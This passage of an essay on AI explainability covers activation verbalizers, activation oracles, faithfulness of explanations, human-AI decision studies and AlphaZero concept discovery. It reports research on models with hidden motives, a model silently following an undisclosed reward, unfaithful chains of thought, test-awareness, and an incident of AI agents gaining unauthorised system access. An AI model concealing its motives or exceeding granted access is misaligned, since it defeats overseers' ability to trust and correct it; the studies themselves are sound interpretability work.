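3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation.
4. Training moves the reconstructor's output closer to the original activation, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a close match.

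The researchers measure the quality of the match by

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Always producing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

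Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never had to read an activation as if it were a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. Both copies first learned from these summaries and scored 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

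The researchers used five tests with known answers to check whether the descriptions had also become more informative. One tested whether a description reveals facts about a user that can be inferred from the conversation. Results improved during training on three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only a little worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

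The descriptions have helped explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, as though the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

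In a more controlled test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had AI agents try to discover it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that agents with access to the descriptions succeeded only 12 to 15% of the time without seeing the data that had created the motive. Agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

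A description may be accurate and still concern something that the model doesn't use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing descriptions and feeding the result back into the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. The difference between the two, Δ, is the direction that leads from the rabbit plan to the mouse plan. They added it to the original activation h:

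h′ = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the strength of the push relative to the size of h. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made the model more likely to write that word, without changing its plan.

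A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but revealed in the system prompt that it would be rewarded for even ones. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, so that even numbers seemed to be penalized. Steering the model with this edit made it much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. This is good evidence that the description had captured something that affected the choice. The reward's effect was fragile, however, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

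### Why false text can give a good reconstruction

The most serious weakness of these descriptions is invented detail. One description of the carrot poem quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the poem. Another, of a passage about Korean royal history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general claims about a text's theme were more often true than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

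The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while the reconstructions improved. One reason may be that a description scores well if it leads to the right region of activations, and a false detail can do this as well as a true one. Suppose the activation is (10, 1). The true description "Korean royal history" might lead the reconstructor to (9, 1), with a squared error of 1, while a description that wrongly names a famous Korean chronicle might lead it to (10, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.25. Training would then favour the false description. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference varied too much to be used for checking individual claims.

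An explanation with a good score can still be incomplete or wrong in other ways. At 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variation, which may include whatever decides the model's answer. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so its output might include its own inferences from an activation, as a powerful probe's can. It may also have picked up patterns from the summaries it was first trained on, which were another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

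People can check an invented quotation against the text, but not a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed how likely the model was to have this suspicion, for example by making test questions look more like real requests, and the descriptions generally changed as expected. They conclude that the method can show whether a suspicion is more common in one situation than in another, but not how strong it is. The method can also miss a suspicion that the model states openly. In one case, descriptions of activations right next to such a statement didn't mention the suspicion.

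Each description also covers a single moment, so it gives the contents of an activation but not the process that produced them. A series of descriptions can suggest a process, but a different method is needed to confirm it. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and it reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The researchers then traced which features had influenced the answer and confirmed that the earlier result had outweighed the calculator's.

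### Asking an activation a question

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about activations in words. These models, called activation oracles, receive the activations along with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The researchers trained them on about a million examples whose answers they could get from the original text. Some examples asked about a model's instructions, others were yes-or-no questions, and many required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations.

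They then tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Other models had learned facts about 100 invented people. Given only the activations for a sentence with a person's name, oracles for the open models correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time.

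These questions are hard, but someone using an oracle on a real problem wouldn't know which answers were correct. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong, and that they don't express uncertainty because nobody trained them to do so. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can also mislead by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and then answering from that text. If a patient's notes mention a fever, an oracle that reports "the model is considering a fever" may only have recovered the notes. The tests with secrets avoid this, since the answers weren't in the text.

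The question can also suggest an answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can answer yes just because that sounds plausible. The verbalizer has no such cue, so its unprompted mention of Russian was better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could change accuracy by 10 percentage points. But people can ask an oracle about exactly what they want to know, while a verbalizer's output may never mention it.

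### A judgement that rests on forty weak cues

Even a perfectly honest explanation of reasoning that does not proceed in steps would have to leave things out. Suppose a model uses forty readings to judge whether a patient needs intensive care. Each reading counts as one point for or against, and the model recommends intensive care if the total is above zero. For one patient, 23 readings are in favour and 17 against, so the total is 6 and the model recommends intensive care. When asked why, it names only a fast pulse, low oxygen and the patient's age.

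All three readings counted in favour of intensive care. But without them the total would have been 20 − 17 = 3, and the model would still have recommended it. If they had been the only readings in favour, the total would have been 3 − 17 = −14, and the model would have recommended against it. So the three readings were neither necessary nor sufficient for the recommendation, although "because of the pulse, the oxygen and the age" implies that they decided it. A better short answer would be "slightly more of the readings pointed towards intensive care than away from it, and no single one was decisive".

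A short list of reasons loses less when the weights are more uneven. If all the readings point the same way, and the strongest supplies half of the total, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, three reasons cover seven-eighths of it. With equal weights, three of forty cover less than a tenth. A table of all forty weights would lose nothing, and experiments by Plunkett and colleagues suggest that models can learn to report weights as numbers, though the researchers tested only five at a time. The table is not enough when the readings affect one another, for example if a fast pulse matters more when oxygen is low. Forty readings form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and there are also groups of three or more to consider. Weak holism therefore makes an explanation difficult because there are so many possible interactions, even if each is easy to state.

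Language also imposes an order, because one clause has to come before another. This is the easiest loss to repair, since anyone describing the two paths Claude uses to add 36 and 59 can say that they ran at the same time.

Content that has no word is a harder problem. A verbalizer can use whole sentences, so it can express more than a lens that returns single tokens. But one word can cover different states, as "coffee" covers Smolensky's patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that models may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into them. The reconstruction score roughly measures how much is missing. A description of several hundred tokens still leaves 20 to 40% of the variation in an activation unexplained, although better training might recover some of it.

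### False explanations and partial ones

An explanation can leave things out and still be true. In the case of the forty readings, it is true that the pulse counted in favour, but false that it decided the outcome. Claude's claim that it carried the one is also false.

The detergent experiment shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Learning the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who gave an expected answer would probably have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation. For the others it may still be true, since a familiar brand comes to mind more easily, but it leaves out the word pairs, without which they would have answered differently. If one of these students also denies that the word pairs had any effect, the explanation is no longer just incomplete but false.

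The same applies to a chain of thought that argues for the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. The text is incomplete if the argument helped to change the model's answer, but false about how the model got there if the model had already settled on the answer and then built an argument for it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting mentions of the hint; they have to change the argument and see whether the answer changes too. Young describes earlier experiments of this kind by Lanham and colleagues, who shortened Claude models' chains of thought or inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

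Explanations of the patient's case can be tested in a similar way. If the pulse, oxygen and age decided the recommendation, replacing those three readings with neutral ones should change it. If no small group of readings was decisive, the recommendation should change only after at least six of the readings in favour are replaced.

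## Whether collaborators need to know the process

Whether collaborators need to know how a machine reached its answer depends on why they want an explanation. A doctor can benefit from a correct diagnosis without knowing the process behind it. But the doctor may also need to decide whether to believe the diagnosis, justify a treatment to the patient, or judge whether the machine will still be reliable at another hospital. Only some of these purposes require knowledge of the process. For the others, it matters less that explanations of unwritten or parallel reasoning are often incomplete.

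### Finding an idea and justifying it

The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments, and the dream has no bearing on whether the structure is right. Philosophers of science say that the dream belongs to the context of discovery and the experiments to the context of justification.

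In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that scientists can use a neural network they don't understand to make a discovery without weakening the justification for it. In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from a knot's geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which gave them good reason to think a connection existed. They then measured how strongly each geometric property affected the network's error. Three stood out, and the mathematicians used these to guess a formula. When they found knots that violated it, they corrected the formula and proved the new version. Anyone can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved.

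In Duede's other case, geophysicists wanted to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. They scored each method by how often it ranked a place that had an aftershock above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant. The network neither took them as inputs nor produced them as outputs, and nobody knows whether it represents them. Duede thinks researchers don't need to know, because the theory improved with these quantities has to pass its own tests.

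The argument helps mathematicians more than doctors. Duede accepts that a network's opacity is a problem when people treat its output as a finding in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it, and gives medical diagnosis as an example. A doctor can treat the machine's diagnosis as a lead and confirm it with a biopsy, but many decisions don't allow for such a test.

*From Hallucination to Reliability*, a 2025 reply to Duede, objects that discovery and justification are often intertwined, because scientists also have to judge when a model's outputs are reliable enough to guide further research. Suppose a laboratory can test only 20 of 10,000 possible drugs and lets a model choose which ones. The tests justify the laboratory's conclusions about those 20, but they won't reveal whether the model passed over the best drug.

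### Trust based on results and on stated reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors trust these drugs because of their results. A convincing explanation can be wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Careful testing is often a better reason to trust a treatment than an explanation of how it works, and the same should apply to machines.

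Some people call it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer a machine that doctors can understand over a more accurate one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, disagree. They point out that clinicians may prefer the system they can understand, and think designers should take this into account, because an accurate system doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore it.

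Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, compares machines with human officials. Suppose a council bans tall buildings. It could scan its members' brains before the vote and publish the images, but residents would learn more from being told that the council wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities. People accept such explanations even though nobody can trace how a brain reaches a decision. Zerilli argues that we should normally hold machines that do the same jobs to the same standard.

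On this account, a good explanation has to be short enough to understand and has to predict what the system will do in other cases, but it doesn't have to describe the mechanism accurately. For example, researchers found that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. This short explanation is enough to show that the classifier used a bad criterion and to predict that it will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

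Zerilli assumes that a machine's stated reasons are at least as good a guide to its behaviour as a person's are. This was plausible for the networks Zerilli had in mind, such as those that score prisoners' risk of reoffending, which are too simple to have hidden motives. It is less plausible for models that write their own explanations, since those explanations can be false. Requiring explanations to predict behaviour offers some protection, because people can change the factor a model cites and see whether its answer changes. But Zerilli concedes that current methods may fail when many features contribute about equally to a decision. For example, if a model recommends intensive care because of forty weak cues, a short list of them predicts its behaviour poorly, and a complete list is too long to be useful.

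### What the radiologists saw in the Swedish trial

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how people can work with a machine that doesn't explain itself. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. The remaining cancers appeared within about two years of a clear result. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result.

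*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes what the radiologists could see. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. If the score was 8 or higher, it also marked suspicious areas on the images and scored each area. It gave no reasons for its scores. Radiologists knew the overall score from the start, but first read the images without the marks and then looked again with them. They were instructed to call back women whose scores were in the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

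The trial is good evidence that radiologists can work well with a machine without knowing how it reaches its conclusions. It can't show whether explanations would have helped them further, because neither group received any. It also can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the assignment of examinations to one or two readers, because the AI group had all three.

The marks were also useful to the radiologists because they showed where to look. A radiologist can judge a marked area independently, even without knowing why the machine marked it. If the woman is called back, further tests can show whether she has cancer. In Duede's terms, the machine helps to discover a possible cancer and a biopsy justifies the diagnosis.

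A low score, by contrast, means that one radiologist reads the images instead of two. This is largely why the AI group needed 44% fewer readings in the earlier analysis. If the score is wrong and the radiologist also misses the cancer, nobody will know until the cancer appears later. Women the machine rates as low risk therefore depend more on its track record than the women it flags do.

Even a trial this large leaves some doubt about what the AI achieved. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening detected 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. The groups were almost equal in size, so screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found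 years later, and others might never have caused harm. Radiologists need longer follow-up to find out, but they don't need to know how the AI works.

Gommers says that the results don't support replacing radiologists, since at least one radiologist still has to read every examination. Blackman, who reviewed the wider debate about explainability in medicine, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

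### Where a track record stops being useful

A track record is evidence of how a system performs in conditions like those in which the record was collected. The Swedish trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Lång, who led it, wants continuous monitoring wherever hospitals introduce such systems, because their effects may differ between screening programmes and change over time. The classifier that relied on snow could have had an excellent record until someone tested it on a photo of a husky in snow.

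Using a prediction can also change the conditions that made it accurate. Zerilli discusses a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had relied on this prediction to send asthma patients home, they would have lost the care that made it accurate, and staff could not have foreseen this from the system's past accuracy. Staff who knew that the system relied on asthma would have had reason to ask why these patients recovered more often, but to answer that they would also have needed to know how hospitals treat them.

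A good track record can also miss rare failures. Suppose a machine has handled 300 cases without a serious mistake. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of doing this. On this evidence alone, a hospital with 50,000 patients a year could not rule out several hundred serious mistakes a year. People who know how the machine works may be able to guess which cases are dangerous and test those first.

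Some track records take too long to collect. People can check a two-week weather forecast after two weeks, but it may take years to learn whether a released prisoner commits another crime. If a parole board keeps someone in prison because of a high risk score, nobody will find out whether that person would have reoffended if released.

### When to trust an unexplained judgement

The same problem arises with human experts who can't explain their judgements. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with opposing views on expert intuition, tried to settle when it deserves trust. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and that the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those regularities. Experienced firefighters and nurses can often meet both conditions,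 but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually can't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement is sound.

Breast cancer screening meets both conditions fairly well. Tumours often leave visible signs, and the developers of the system in the Swedish trial trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with over 10,000 cancers labelled from biopsy results. Some of the labels marked cancers that were visible on an earlier mammogram but missed by radiologists, so the system could learn from feedback that those radiologists didn't have when they read the images.

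A machine can meet the second condition more easily than a person, because it can learn from far more cases than anyone could see in a lifetime. But it can't make up for an environment without regularities or for misleading feedback. For example, records used to predict crime may show whom the police arrested rather than who committed an offence.

General-purpose language models make these conditions harder to apply. The same model may read a scan, draft a contract and advise someone on whether to change careers. Feedback on scans can be plentiful and accurate, while the right career choice may never become clear. The model may still sound equally confident about both, and its record on one task is therefore weak evidence about another. Someone who doesn't know the process needs to know at least how often people have tested the model on this kind of question, and what counted as a right answer.

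### Responsibility and consistency

People expect more of a decision than accuracy. Zerilli imagines a risk assessment tool that gives someone a high score partly because they have Hispanic heritage and a sibling who was once convicted for union picketing. The person would have grounds to challenge the score in court, even if such scores predicted crime well, but to do so they would need to know which factors counted against them.

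Reasons also matter when something goes wrong. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability. It begins with an incident in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to computer systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A record of an agent's commands can establish what it did, but the right response also depends on why, and the same commands could fit more than one explanation. Clearer instructions might prevent a repetition if the agent misunderstood its permissions, but probably not if it represented the action as forbidden and went ahead anyway.

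This is a strong case for being able to investigate a system's process, but it doesn't show that every user needs an explanation of every answer. Investigators need an aircraft's flight recorder after a crash, but passengers don't need to read it. Unlike a passenger, a doctor may have to justify a treatment, and may be able to do so with evidence that supports it even if the machine didn't use that evidence. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. This is reasonable as long as the doctor doesn't present the justification as a report of how the machine decided.

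In *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, Queloz thinks that users need an account of the process less than they need a model's claims to fit together, which Queloz calls systematicity. This demands more than Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity, which was only the ability to think related thoughts. Queloz wants a model's explanations to be consistent with its other outputs, connected to them by reasons, and based on a small number of principles.

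Suppose a model advises against a drug for one patient because of poor kidney function, then recommends it for another whose kidneys are just as bad. Each explanation might look sensible alone. A doctor who sees both can tell, without looking inside the model, that it is either relying on a factor missing from its explanations or applying the stated reason inconsistently.

A model can be consistently wrong, and a claim that conflicts with what people believe may be a discovery. Zerilli warns against dismissing a system's findings just because they are counterintuitive and nobody can yet explain them. A conflict is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the model or the people are wrong.

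### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects the idea that people must choose between an accurate black box and an explanation added afterwards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that such explanations can't be completely faithful. If a simple explanation reproduced everything the black box does, people could use the explanation instead. If it agrees with the black box in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users may not know which ones.

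Rudin proposes instead that we build models people can understand from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points system. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, these models are often about as accurate as complicated ones. Zerilli, who disagrees with Rudin about explanations, gives an example that supports this. A tool that American authorities used to predict reoffending drew on 137 variables, but other researchers could predict its results from little more than a person's age and number of previous convictions.

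The argument is strongest for decisions of this kind. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that can summarise a patient's history or solve a competition maths problem. Readable models may also help their users less than expected. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites studies in which people did not make significantly better decisions with a model that was understandable from the start than with a black box that had explanations added. A readable model is still easier to audit and to challenge in court, which are among the uses Rudin cares about most.

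### What explanations do to the people who read them

Designers often hope that explanations will lead to appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept a machine's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They had help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

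People did better with the system's help than either they or the system did alone, but the explanations did not add to this improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025), people read answers from language models and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Their estimates became more realistic when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect how confident the model was. A truthful statement of uncertainty therefore helped people even though it didn't describe the model's process.

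People also have trouble working out which parts of a written explanation mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg experimented on models' reasoning texts to determine which steps influenced later ones, then asked people to identify the influential steps. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

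Users who read a model's chain of thought may misunderstand how the model used it, even if the model needed that text to reach its answer. They naturally assume that a sentence beginning with "therefore" depends on the sentence before it, but the model may have produced it because of something much earlier. To avoid this mistake, they would need the results of experiments that test which earlier text influenced each sentence, and most users have no access to those.

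*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI across many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI system, and worse than the system alone when the system was better. Losses were typical of tasks that required a decision, while results were more favourable for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Explanations made no significant difference to these results.

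The Swedish trial doesn't contradict this. It compared radiologists with and without AI support, but had no group in which the AI worked alone. So it found the first kind of benefit, an improvement on what people do without AI, but couldn't test for the second.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments that appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and none of the studies of explanations described here used the strongest current models. Accepting every answer from a better model leads to fewer mistakes. But as models improve, they will also more often be better than the people checking them, and human involvement tended to lower performance in that situation. Explanations from current models may be more informative but also more persuasive, so it is unclear whether they would change this pattern.

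### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and that describing how the machine found the answer makes little difference. They offer this as the reason explanations so rarely help.

Suppose a machine is asked whether there is a way through a maze. If it only answers "yes", a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws a path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept the correct paths and solve only the mazes where the machine failed. This can work even if the machine is less accurate than the person. Computer scientists know many problems like this, where finding a solution may take an enormous amount of work but checking one is quick.

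The check works in only one direction, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. A small change to the question can also make the explanation useless. If the maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest, a path to one of them doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if the machine drew the shortest path to each exit.

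Highlighting the text that led a machine to its answer doesn't always let a reader check the answer. If a machine is asked where Albert Einstein was born, it can answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, and the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it is asked whether a film review is positive, it can answer "positive" and highlight the sentence in which the reviewer praises the special effects. The highlight may correctly show what led to the answer, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read the whole review to check.

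Fok and Weld tested their account against 29 results from earlier studies:

| Did the explanation allow people to check the answer? | Results | Did people with AI do better than both people alone and AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

Two of the three results in the middle row are for the two kinds of task in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results had been published, and there are only five successes. An experiment that varied only how easy an answer is to check would be stronger evidence.

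An explanation of the machine's process can reveal a mistake, for example if a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps, because a machine can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, and then the explanation doesn't reveal the mistake. The machine can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the person may reject a correct answer or, at best, has to solve the problem from scratch.

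On this account, a false description of the process can be more useful than a true one. Claude's claim that it carried the one when adding 36 and 59 was false, but anyone can use that method to confirm that the answer is 95. A list of the thousands of numbers that actually produced the answer would be accurate, but nobody could use it to check the sum. The false claim still does harm if the user relies on it to predict how Claude will handle other sums.

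Collaborators can often do without knowing the process behind a single decision if they can easily check the result, as they can with computer-checked proofs in mathematics. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults, audit a system and predict whether it will work in new conditions. Many medical and legal judgements cannot be checked easily. If a recommendation depends on forty weak cues, no short explanation will let a doctor verify it. The doctor then has to rely on the machine's record with similar patients or make an independent judgement.

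### A thousand answers from a machine that is right 90% of the time

Checking a machine's answers can increase the number of questions a person gets right. Suppose a machine answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A person who accepts every answer gets 900 right. If a check catches half of the 100 errors and never rejects a correct answer, the person accepts 950 answers, of which 900 are right, and works out the other 50 alone. Getting 70% of those right adds 35, for a total of 935.

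A real check will also reject some correct answers, and the person will then get some of those wrong:

| Policy | Correct answers accepted | Errors accepted | Answers the person works out | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 900 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Check with no false alarms | 900 | 50 | 50 | 935 |
| Check that rejects 10% of correct answers | 810 | 50 | 140 | 908 |
| Check that rejects 20% of correct answers | 720 | 50 | 230 | 881 |

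In general, the check changes the share of correct answers by

h × c × (1 − a) − (1 − h) × f × a

where a is the machine's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the check catches, f the share of its correct answers that the check rejects, and h the person's accuracy on the rejected questions. The first term is what the person gains by correcting errors, and the second is what the person loses by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. In this example the check is worth using only if f is below about 13%. If the rejected questions are harder than average and the person gets only 40% of them right, f has to be below about 4%.

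A merely persuasive explanation can seem to help. Suppose a machine answers 1,000 questions and gets 90% right. Without an explanation, a person accepts 80% of its answers at random and answers the rest themselves, getting 70% of those right, for a total of 720 + 140 = 860 correct answers. With a persuasive explanation, the person accepts 95%, again at random, and the total rises to 855 + 35 = 890. The person is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accepting every answer would have raised the total to 900. If the machine were right only 60% of the time, the same explanation would lower the total from 620 to 605. Researchers who measure only whether accuracy rose can't distinguish this effect from that of a useful check.

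Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, because nobody can apply it until the right answer is known. If the person in this example cannot check the machine's answers, accepting them all is the best policy, yet the definition counts this as inappropriate in 100 cases. They prefer to ask whether the person relies on whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgement or the machine's, given what they know at the time.

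Relying on a machine appropriately doesn't guarantee good results either. Fok and Weld imagine a machine that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether its answer is right. With its help, Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, would be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time, and Blake, who is right half the time alone, would be right 55% of the time. Both rely on the machine in the same nearly perfect way, and most of the difference between their results comes from how accurate they are without it.

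The time each check takes also matters. If a check takes one minute and working out an answer takes 20, checking all 1,000 answers and redoing 50 takes 2,000 minutes, compared with 20,000 for doing everything by hand. If a check takes 20 minutes, the total is 21,000. The answers would still be more accurate than the person's own, but someone with patients waiting would probably stop checking and accept the machine's answers.

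## Whether people can learn what the machine knows

An explanation of one answer may not help with the next, but someone who learned the idea behind the answers could judge new cases alone. If a model has detected an early sign of disease in 10,000 scans, for example, a doctor who learns to see that sign can look for it in the next patient. Teaching may also work where explaining fails, because people can learn an idea from examples even when nobody has a word for it, as they do when they learn to recognise a friend's handwriting.

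Chess is a good place to test whether people can learn from a machine, because programs have played better than people for decades and players can test a plan by playing it out. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

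### Directions that separate a good plan from a worse one

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In any position, the search produces a preferred line of moves and other lines that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activation after each move of both kinds of line. They then looked for a direction v in the activations such that

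v · h⁺(t) ≥ v · h⁻(t) for every move t

where h⁺(t) is the activation after t moves of the preferred line and h⁻(t) the activation after t moves of a weaker one. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products.

Suppose an activation has three numbers. Over two moves, it is (5, 2, 1) and then (6, 1, 3) in the preferred line, and (3, 2, 4) and then (4, 3, 3) in the weaker line. The direction (1, 0, 0) passes because 5 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 4. The direction (0, 1, 0) fails at the second move, where 1 is less than 3. Among the directions that pass, the method selects one with small entries, which tends to set most of them to zero and leave out anything irrelevant to the plan. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

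They also compared the preferred line with weaker lines that branch off one or more moves later, so that each direction had more tests to pass. But one position still supplies few comparisons, and an activation in one of the layers they used has 16,384 numbers, so some direction will almost always pass, whether or not it represents an idea that applies to other positions.

### Keeping the ideas that are new and teachable

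The researchers therefore filtered the candidates, starting from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. An idea that separates them is probably one that AlphaZero learned late.

For each candidate, the researchers collected example positions in which the same direction again scored AlphaZero's preferred line above a weaker one at every move. As a "student", they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full-strength version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the others. If the examples share a useful idea, the student should improve more on the test examples than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

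To find out which of the remaining ideas were new to people, Schut and colleagues compared activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from grandmasters' games. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

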